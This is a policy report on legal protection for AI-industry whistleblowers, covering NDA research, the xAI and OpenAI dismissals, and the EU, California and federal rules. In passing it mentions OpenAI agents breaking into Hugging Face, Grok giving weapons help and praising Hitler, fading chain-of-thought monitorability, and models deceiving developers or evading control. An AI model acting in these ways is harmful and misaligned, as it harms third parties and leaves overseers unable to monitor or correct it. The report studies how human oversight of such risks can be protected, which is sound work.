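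GAO chose the agencies and organisations by judgement and did not survey employees, so it cannot estimate how many people these agreements silence, at AI developers or anywhere else. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says GAO "found" that broad agreements deter reports even when they are unenforceable. More accurately, most of the organisations GAO interviewed believed this.

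Fear of reporting is sometimes justified. An employee who tells the FTC that an AI company is deceiving its customers may be right to think that the agency cannot protect their job. The FTC told GAO that it has no statutory authority to protect people who report to it against retaliation, and OSHA generally cannot act on their behalf either.

### When three states narrowed the agreements

In 2019, California and New Jersey stopped employers from using secrecy agreements to hide certain unlawful conduct at work, and Illinois did the same in 2020. California's law covers any unlawful act in the workplace, while the other two focus on discrimination, harassment and retaliation. If the agreements had been silencing people, employees in these states should have begun to say more.

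Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, tested this with about 3.7 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously. They compared reviews from before and after the laws, and reviews from the three states with those from the rest of the country. They also compared industries where non-disclosure agreements are common with those where they are rarer, which helps to separate the effect of the agreements from that of other workplace laws the states passed at about the same time. The share of workers bound by an agreement ranged from 41 per cent in construction to 70 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services.

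The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the final results of the published study. Average ratings fell by about 6 per cent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. Reviewers wrote roughly 8 per cent more about their workplace's disadvantages, but no more about its advantages.

The 2022 version put the rise in mentions of harassment at 22 per cent, which was only about four extra mentions per 1,000 reviews, compared with an average of 19. People who gave poor ratings also became less likely to hide their job titles. On average, 16 per cent hid them, and the laws reduced that share by about 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that reviewers were less afraid of being identified.

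Official complaints matter more to regulators than online reviews, but the evidence on complaints is weaker. Sockin and colleagues found that sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26 per cent. However, they could not compare industries for these charges, and charges by women had already begun to rise before the laws. They also estimated that safety inspections prompted by complaints rose by 43 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant, and the pandemic had given workers new reasons to complain.

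In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) studied how the same laws affected press coverage of 2,293 listed companies. The average company was the subject of 3.9 articles a quarter, and the laws added about 0.24, or roughly one extra article a year. Articles became more negative, and more of them cited employees or anonymous sources. The increase in non-financial news came from companies with larger workforces, where leaks are harder to trace. A similar law might therefore have less effect on a small safety team at a frontier developer.

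In both studies, people said more once the legal risk had fallen, which is evidence of a chilling effect. The studies also show that employees respond to changes in the law. Making the clauses void would have achieved little if void clauses silenced people as effectively as valid ones. Neither study can show how many people stayed silent after the laws changed.

The laws also banned retaliation, so some people may have spoken up because of that protection. Publicity mattered too. When Sockin and colleagues controlled for news coverage of secrecy agreements, the estimated effect on ratings shrank by a fifth and the effect on hidden job titles by about a quarter. Only three states changed their laws, so it is difficult to rule out some other cause those states had in common.

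### Protection and false reports in the laboratory

Outside a laboratory, nobody can count the wrongdoing that goes unreported. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, avoided this problem by having 648 people, nearly all of them students in Hamburg, play a game for money. In each round, an employer could profit by breaking a rule, which harmed a third party. An employee saw what the employer had done and could file a true or false report. A prosecutor who could not see what had happened then decided whether to pay for an investigation. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee.

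In one version, the employer could not dismiss anyone who had made a report. This gave employees a reason to make a false report if they were less productive than the person who would replace them, because the employer otherwise had a reason to dismiss them.

| Result | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 64% | 89% |
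| Less productive employees who reported when there was no wrongdoing | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported when there was no wrongdoing | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Wrongdoing that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection led to more true reports but did not improve detection, because prosecutors became less willing to act on reports. It also did not discourage employers from breaking the rule.

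False reports explain only part of the prosecutors' reluctance. In another version, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the wrongdoing. False reports then fell to 19 per cent among less productive employees and 5 per cent among the others, while true reports remained common. Reports were more reliable than in the version without protection, but prosecutors still investigated only 79 per cent of them. The prosecutors may have underestimated how reliable the reports were.

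The game probably exaggerates the number of false reports, because a false report cost the employee nothing and guaranteed their job. In a real workplace it can damage a career, and Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports there. The Whistleblower Directive's reasonable-grounds test and its penalties for lying should also discourage them.

But regulators do receive many useless reports. SEC officials told GAO that two people had submitted more than 14,000 tips between them in the 2024 financial year. The tax authority receives hundreds of purely speculative claims and uses significant resources to answer them. Both agencies pay rewards, which may attract such claims. Bigus and Momsen (2023) report in *Whistleblowing* that, in economic theory, rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. Large numbers of weak reports would be a particular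 problem for the AI Office because it has a small staff.

### Punishing the clause itself

A company usually risks very little by putting a void clause in a contract, since the worst a court will normally do is refuse to enforce it. But SEC Rule 21F-17 bans impeding reports to the agency, and Sayidali and colleagues explain that merely imposing a silencing agreement can violate the rule, whether or not the agreement silences anyone. The SEC therefore doesn't have to find an employee who wanted to report something but was too frightened.

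By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reports, compared with five over retaliation, according to GAO. Eleven of the 32 came in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year. J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the largest penalty, $18 million, in January 2024. The firm had asked clients who received certain payments from it to sign confidentiality agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not approach the SEC themselves. A contract can therefore break the rule even if it lets people cooperate with an investigation, because an investigation may never begin unless someone volunteers information.

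The rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it would not normally help an engineer whose contract stopped her from telling another agency about a dangerous model. The SEC also cannot reverse a dismissal, although a whistleblower can sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

The SEC is the only American agency that GAO lists as taking direct action against such clauses. The FTC and the Department of Labor have publicly declared that clauses blocking reports to them are unenforceable. OSHA, which is part of the Department of Labor, will not close a settled retaliation case if the settlement restricts future reports to the government.

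EU law could in principle punish a silencing clause too. The Whistleblower Directive requires penalties for hindering a report or attempting to hinder one. A clause that silenced nobody might therefore count as an attempt, but the Directive does not say whether putting it in a contract is enough, so the answer depends on national law.

The EU rules cover far more subjects than the SEC's, and they also protect reports made inside the company. But the fines can be much smaller. Germany's maximum is €500,000, a small fraction of what J.P. Morgan Securities paid. It is also harder to tell whether the EU rules are working, because the member states' yearly figures would not show whether anyone had been fined over a clause.

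### Other reasons for silence

An employer could fairly object that none of these researchers observed anyone withholding a report out of fear. Sockin and colleagues, for example, saw reviews become more negative and inferred that people were disclosing experiences they had previously kept quiet about, but they could not check whether the reviews were true.

People also stay silent for reasons unrelated to contracts. Among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, doubt that anyone would act was about as common as fear of retaliation. The engineer in the worked example would have reported despite the clause if she had put the chance of success at 25 per cent. Some AI staff may agree with their managers that a risk is acceptable, or think they can do more good by staying on friendly terms with them.

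A survey could help separate these motives. AIWI and Coventry University have invited staff at six frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to answer anonymous questions about what stops them from speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report. The results may overstate how worried staff are, because worried employees may be more likely to answer a whistleblower group's survey.

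Some silence is also useful. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* describes an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a security weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. At an AI developer, similar knowledge could help someone steal a model's weights. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that secrets leaked when firms dropped their noncompetes, but every worker in that experiment still had a non-disclosure agreement, so the result casts doubt only on the need for noncompetes.

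Weakening secrecy agreements can also hurt employees. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, found that startups hired fewer women after states weakened these agreements, apparently because the firms saw greater legal risk. The startups also promoted more women and lost more male managers. By analogy, an AI developer that feared safety complaints might avoid hiring people known for raising them.

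The three states' laws left trade secrets protected, and Holstead and colleagues found no increase in financial news about the companies affected. An AI developer could likewise forbid staff to reveal model weights or training methods while stating plainly that they may report wrongdoing to a regulator. The ban would still deter theft, and employees would not need to hire a lawyer to find out whether they could report.

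## Dismissals after safety concerns: xAI in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

xAI dismissed Devin Kim, an engineer working on safety, in September 2025. About a year later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All four say the real reason was that they had raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders on safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are right, partly because the companies paid them to do exactly that.

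### Devin Kim's case against xAI

Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) contains only his side. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to AI Directory.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built the system that thousands of workers later used to collect training data. xAI promoted him that December, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. He alleges that he then gave several warnings about Grok, the company's chatbot.

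| Date | Alleged warning | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Safety work had too little support and too few resources | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable help with making bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| July 2025 | The same danger, with a proposal for stronger tests and for training Grok to refuse | The head of a research team |
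| August 2025 | A written report that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups | The legal department, Ba and others |
| 12 September 2025 | An update on the discrimination project | Elon Musk |

Kim alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and once said AI would kill everyone anyway. In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler on X, and Kim moved to the safety team full time.

Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings in the week of 15 September. That Monday evening, three days after Kim met Musk, Ba told Kim the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks from the meeting with Ba, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the decision. Kim also says Hendrycks told him later that night that Ba had kept changing his reason. American courts often treat an employer's shifting reasons as a sign that the stated one is false, so Hendrycks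 could be an important witness.

Kim's main claim relies on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which forbids employers to punish people for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law. A report to a manager can count. The section does not cover warnings about danger alone, so Kim has to connect his to particular laws. He cites a federal ban on distributing information about bombs and weapons of mass destruction, a California policy on AI and discrimination, and rules against misleading consumers. The federal ban applies only if the distributor knows that the recipient intends a violent crime, which is hard to show when a chatbot answers strangers. The California policy describes what "should" happen, so a court might not treat it as binding on companies.

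Kim doesn't have to prove that xAI broke any of these laws, only that he had reasonable cause to believe it did. xAI could still argue that he was warning about danger at the time and only later looked for statutes that applied. The complaint quotes none of his messages to Ba. The August report is probably his best evidence, because he put a finding of discrimination in writing and sent it to the company's lawyers.

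That report also matters for his second claim, under section 98.6 of the Labor Code. Since 2024, it has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, and xAI dismissed Kim within seven weeks. He also claims wrongful dismissal, unfair competition and breach of the duty of good faith, alleging in the last claim that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. He is asking for lost pay and punitive damages, among other things. He could not have used California's SB 53, because it took effect in January 2026.

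Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that EU law required, until Musk intervened. This is the most specific breach in the complaint, and Kim does not say he reported it. If true, the allegation is evidence of Ba's attitude to safety rules, but it does not show that Ba punished Kim for making a report.

Kim filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, which Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) said should raise about $75 billion. He now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Neither fact bears on why Ba dismissed him, though xAI could cite both to suggest that he wanted to apply pressure or get publicity. Kim has asked for a jury trial, which cases like this often take years to reach.

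### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

Korbak and Balesni worked on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. People who read this text can sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave. Both also helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wang co-led work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development. The three describe their roles in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

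The most detailed account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Much of it concerns Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. He had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face incident, hired him as a contractor to analyse the records. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, so his job gave him grounds to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had reason to worry about what else its staff discussed with Greenblatt, because its model designs are among its most valuable secrets.

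METR's access had already caused disagreement. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would see too little. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, and METR published its findings in late August.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Journal first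 reported the dismissals on 1 October.

### Three explanations and a denial

Each researcher reports hearing a different reason. Korbak says a manager told him that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", and that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He says he received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

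Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He had shared a proposal similar to Greenblatt's with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says the company authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets from the version he sent.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company had given her access for recruiting. She says she asked IT staff to remove it, but they never did. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately. OpenAI replied that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

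All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI's explanation became broader over the following days but no more specific. On 1 October it said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said that Signal was not an approved app but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. In a 9 October statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed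 anyone for raising concerns and remained "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

### The letter and the reactions to it

Korbak and colleagues published their letter on 8 October and addressed it to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also wanted written rules on how staff may work with external groups, because the dismissals had left employees "guessing where the line is". Their main recommendations did not include getting their jobs back. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

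Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but it is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. Employees who don't know what conduct led to the dismissals may avoid harmless conversations as well as forbidden ones.

When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the dismissals, current employees had said nothing in public, but some former employees had. Pamela Mishkin thought the dismissals would discourage dissent and undermine outside evaluation, and Girish Sastry accused OpenAI of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. METR declined to comment to NPR.

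Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said on the day of the first report, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, including Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

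The letter mentioned two other OpenAI employees. According to the New York Times, they had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had left these warnings out of an earlier reply to Casar. This reported exchange is stronger evidence of managers overriding a safety concern than anything the three dismissed researchers have published.

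The legislators asked for an answer by 13 November, but a letter from individual members, unlike a committee subpoena, cannot compel one. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and the three researchers do not appear to have sued.

### What OpenAI allowed afterwards

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

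The terms give employees little opportunity to speak to an assessor in confidence. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

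These rules protect OpenAI's secrets and tell staff more clearly what they may do. But an employee who wants to report a manager's mistake would be unwise to treat an assessor as a whistleblowing channel. In its arrangement with METR, Anthropic instead told staff to share information except in certain categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as the design of its models. An Anthropic employee can therefore check whether a subject is off limits before talking about it.

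California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices. Bonta accused the company of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and OpenAI called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The case could make internal documents public, but a win for the state would not give dismissed employees their jobs back.

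### Why these disputes are hard to settle

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans for erotica in ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. A company can discover a real violation and also be glad to lose a critic, so even proof of the misconduct would not show whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for the same thing.

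Under California law, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In the OpenAI case, the best evidence would be how the company treated others who used Signal with disappearing messages. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. If dozens of colleagues used it with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look weak, but probably only the company knows whether they did.

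Some facts support OpenAI. By the researchers' count, 394 of its employees signed the July 2026 open letter calling for slower AI development, so it was evidently not dismissing everyone who took that view. Korbak had written on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. But a company that wanted to discourage dissent would need to dismiss only a few prominent people.

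The public cannot see the evidence that might settle the matter. OpenAI has fair reasons to withhold some of it, because a detailed account could reveal the secrets it was trying to protect or damage the researchers' reputations. Disappearing messages also make it harder for a company to find out whether someone leaked. But these reasons do not explain why OpenAI would refuse to give the three researchers a written explanation in private, as they say it did. They already know what they did and could answer a specific charge.

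Giving a specific reason for a dismissal can also hurt a company. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Mowshowitz recalls that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he was fired for, and thinks this made the company look worse. A lawyer might well advise a company to say as little as possible, whether its reasons were good or bad.

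In 2006 the US Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect statements that government employees make as part of their official duties. The decision does not apply to private companies, but a whistleblower statute that adopted its reasoning could leave most of what a safety researcher says unprotected. Since 2014, however, California's section 1102.5 has protected reports even when making them is part of the employee's duties. This helps Kim, whose assignment was to test Grok for bias.

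The evidence is even harder to interpret when raising concerns is part of someone's daily work. If an accountant reports fraud for the first time and loses her job a week later, the timing is suspicious, but a safety researcher may give a warning every week, so any dismissal will come soon after one. The timing in Kim's case is better evidence than most because Ba acted just before a particular presentation, though xAI could answer that it was ending a project that had gone badly. It is often difficult to separate the quality of a safety researcher's work from the content of their warnings.

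OpenAI told Korbak to share information with METR, presumably within limits, and he would have had to judge those limits many times a day. A company has to be able to discipline someone who deliberately crosses such limits, but without written rules it can choose afterwards which conversations to call unauthorised.

### If the three had worked in Dublin

If OpenAI had employed the three through an Irish subsidiary and everything else had happened as they describe, the Whistleblower Directive could have covered their warnings in August and September, provided those warnings concerned breaches of the AI Act. The Directive does not exclude people whose job includes finding problems, and Article 87 of the Act, which brings reports of such breaches under the Directive, applied from 2 August 2026.

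The greatest obstacle is that none of the three has publicly described reporting a breach. Making a good argument about safety policy is not enough, even if the concern behind it is serious.

| Researcher | What might count as a report | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Internal warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents | He would have to connect them to a legal duty |
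| Balesni | A proposal to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning | It recommends a policy for future models |
| Wang | Calls to slow AI development | They do not identify a breach |

Korbak has the best case. If Astra was on the EU market and managers refused to assess how its less visible reasoning affected systemic risks, he could have had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of Article 55 of the AI Act. But according to the researchers' letter, he was working on the cause of the decline in monitorability, which suggests that OpenAI was at least investigating the problem. His complaint that METR would see too little is weaker, because the Act does not entitle METR to a particular level of access.

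The two unnamed employees who warned about poor monitoring during tests described something closer to a breach. But they spoke months before Article 87 applied, so they would have needed to rely on another area of EU law.

METR was probably not a permitted recipient. OpenAI engaged it to investigate an incident, not to run an internal reporting channel, and no member state has designated it as an authority. As a nonprofit, METR might count as a recipient of a public disclosure, but a private message to its contractor hardly makes information public. If a court treated the message as a public disclosure, the researchers would have to meet the strict conditions of Article 15. They have not said that they went to an authority first, and a fear about future models would be unlikely to count as an imminent danger.

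The Directive would therefore do little to protect the researchers for their conversations with Greenblatt. They would do better to argue that OpenAI had authorised the conversations, that no secrets were revealed, and that the company was really punishing them for what they had said internally.

That argument has its own weakness, because the Directive protects internal reports made through the channels it requires. Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack group of about two dozen people, including Pachocki, and discussed his own version with a board member. A court might regard this as ordinary debate. But Ireland's act protects disclosures to an employer without requiring a formal channel. It also covers danger to health or safety, so Korbak might not need to identify a breach of the AI Act.

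Irish law does not protect reports of wrongdoing that it is the worker's or employer's job to detect or investigate, unless the wrongdoing involves an act or omission by the employer. Korbak's job included investigating the Hugging Face incident, but the investigation concerned OpenAI's own agents and safeguards, so the exclusion should not remove protection from a report that the company had failed to monitor them.

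Under the Directive, Korbak would have to prove that he had made a protected report and then lost his job. Ireland's act makes the first step easier by presuming that a disclosure is protected unless proven otherwise. OpenAI would then have to prove that it had justified grounds for dismissing him. It would need to show what he did, which rule he broke, and why it would have dismissed him even without the report, rather than simply cite a breach of trust.

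The missing Signal messages would then hurt OpenAI's case, because OpenAI would have the burden of proof. It could still win by showing that Korbak knew he was not allowed to use disappearing messages for work and that it had dismissed others for doing so. If it proved that he had leaked a trade secret for reasons unrelated to any protected report, the Directive would not protect him from dismissal.

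Wang would find it much harder to reach that stage, because her calls to slow AI development were not a report of wrongdoing. Ordinary Irish employment law might help her more, since it generally requires an employer to justify dismissing anyone with at least a year's service. An employee can also demand the main grounds for the dismissal in writing, and the employer has 14 days to provide them. All three could have used that right without proving that they were whistleblowers.

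## United States law: California's SB 53 and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Most staff of the largest developers work under American contracts, so they could not use the Irish rights that might have helped the three OpenAI researchers. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, has protected some of these staff since January 2026. A broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before Congress since May 2025.

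### Which employees SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Some duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that results in injury or property damage, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The definition covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities and probably an engineer who secures the weights,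 but probably not a product engineer who happens to find a falsified test result. It does not mention contractors, former staff or job applicants, all of whom the Whistleblower Directive protects.

An analysis by the California Legislature describes a version of the bill that protected any employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong, because section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which Devin Kim invokes against xAI, still protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for breaches of its own rules. But employees outside the narrowed eligibility lack protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

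### Fifty victims or a billion dollars

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if it results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

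The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves out some grave dangers. The hypothetical engineer in Munich found that a model gave usable instructions for attacking a water company's control systems. If a person carries out the attack, the model has not acted without human oversight, and hacking instructions do not normally count as help with one of the listed weapons. A researcher in San Francisco with the same test results might therefore have no protection for reporting the danger, even if she expected thousands of victims. A chatbot that encouraged many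 vulnerable users to harm themselves would probably fall outside the definition too, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

A covered employee can also report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, regardless of how many people it might hurt. These rules require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They also prohibit all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and require them to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this protection when they write that the law protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

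A large developer breaks California law if it skips a test that it committed to in its framework. This rule is clearer than the EU AI Act, under which failing to follow a framework is only evidence of a breach. But the company writes the framework, and its lawyers can keep the commitments vague.

### Whom a covered employee can tell

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list newspapers, campaign groups, outside evaluators or the EU's AI Office. It also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although it requires that office to collect incident reports from the public. An employee who wants to tell the office would be wise to send the same report to the attorney general, who has a whistleblower hotline.

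Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company. They must update the whistleblower every month on the investigation, whereas the Directive allows a company three months to give feedback. They must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in the report.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, be identified anyway, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismissed them.

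SB 53 requires every frontier developer to tell covered employees about their rights, through a notice at work or in writing each year. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes this requirement and the protection for internal reports. The notices could correct mistaken beliefs like those Prescott and Starr found among people with noncompete clauses. SB 53 also forbids developers from even entering into a contract that prevents a protected report, much as SEC Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC.

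### Proof and remedies

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw) uses California's general rule on proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

The most useful remedy may be an early injunction. An employee can ask for one before trial, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. For an engineer whose shares vest next month, a quick order suspending her dismissal could be worth more than damages several years later. The company may still discipline her for conduct unrelated to the claim.

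An employee who sues successfully under SB 53 can recover legal fees. The law sets no amount for lost pay or shares, which employees must seek under other state laws. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation for conduct such as making false statements or ignoring their own frameworks, but not for retaliation.

From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees, which should at least show whether anyone is using the law.

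### What the federal bill would add

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. He said that too many people in AI felt unable to speak up when they saw something wrong (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). The bill extends beyond AI developers, so a nurse who warned a regulator about a hospital's dangerous diagnostic system might qualify.

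The bill protects reports of breaches of federal law connected with AI, and of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. It also protects reports of a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of victims. LawAI, a legal research group, considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature, because section 1102.5 covers only breaches of law.

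The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, any member of Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, but not disclosures to the press. A whistleblower who lost their job would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court and have a jury trial if the department had not decided within 180 days. The burden of proof is essentially the same as in SB 53.

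A successful whistleblower would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the claim into private arbitration first.

### The attempts to pass it

Supporters first sought backing from the Senate committee that handles labour law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups asking the labour committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill.

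In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential legislation. Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

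In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that avoids a recorded vote but that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

The defence bill was also unfinished. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), when Congress returned after the November elections, it still had to negotiate the final text and resolve disputes over military spending and Iran. If neither bill passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

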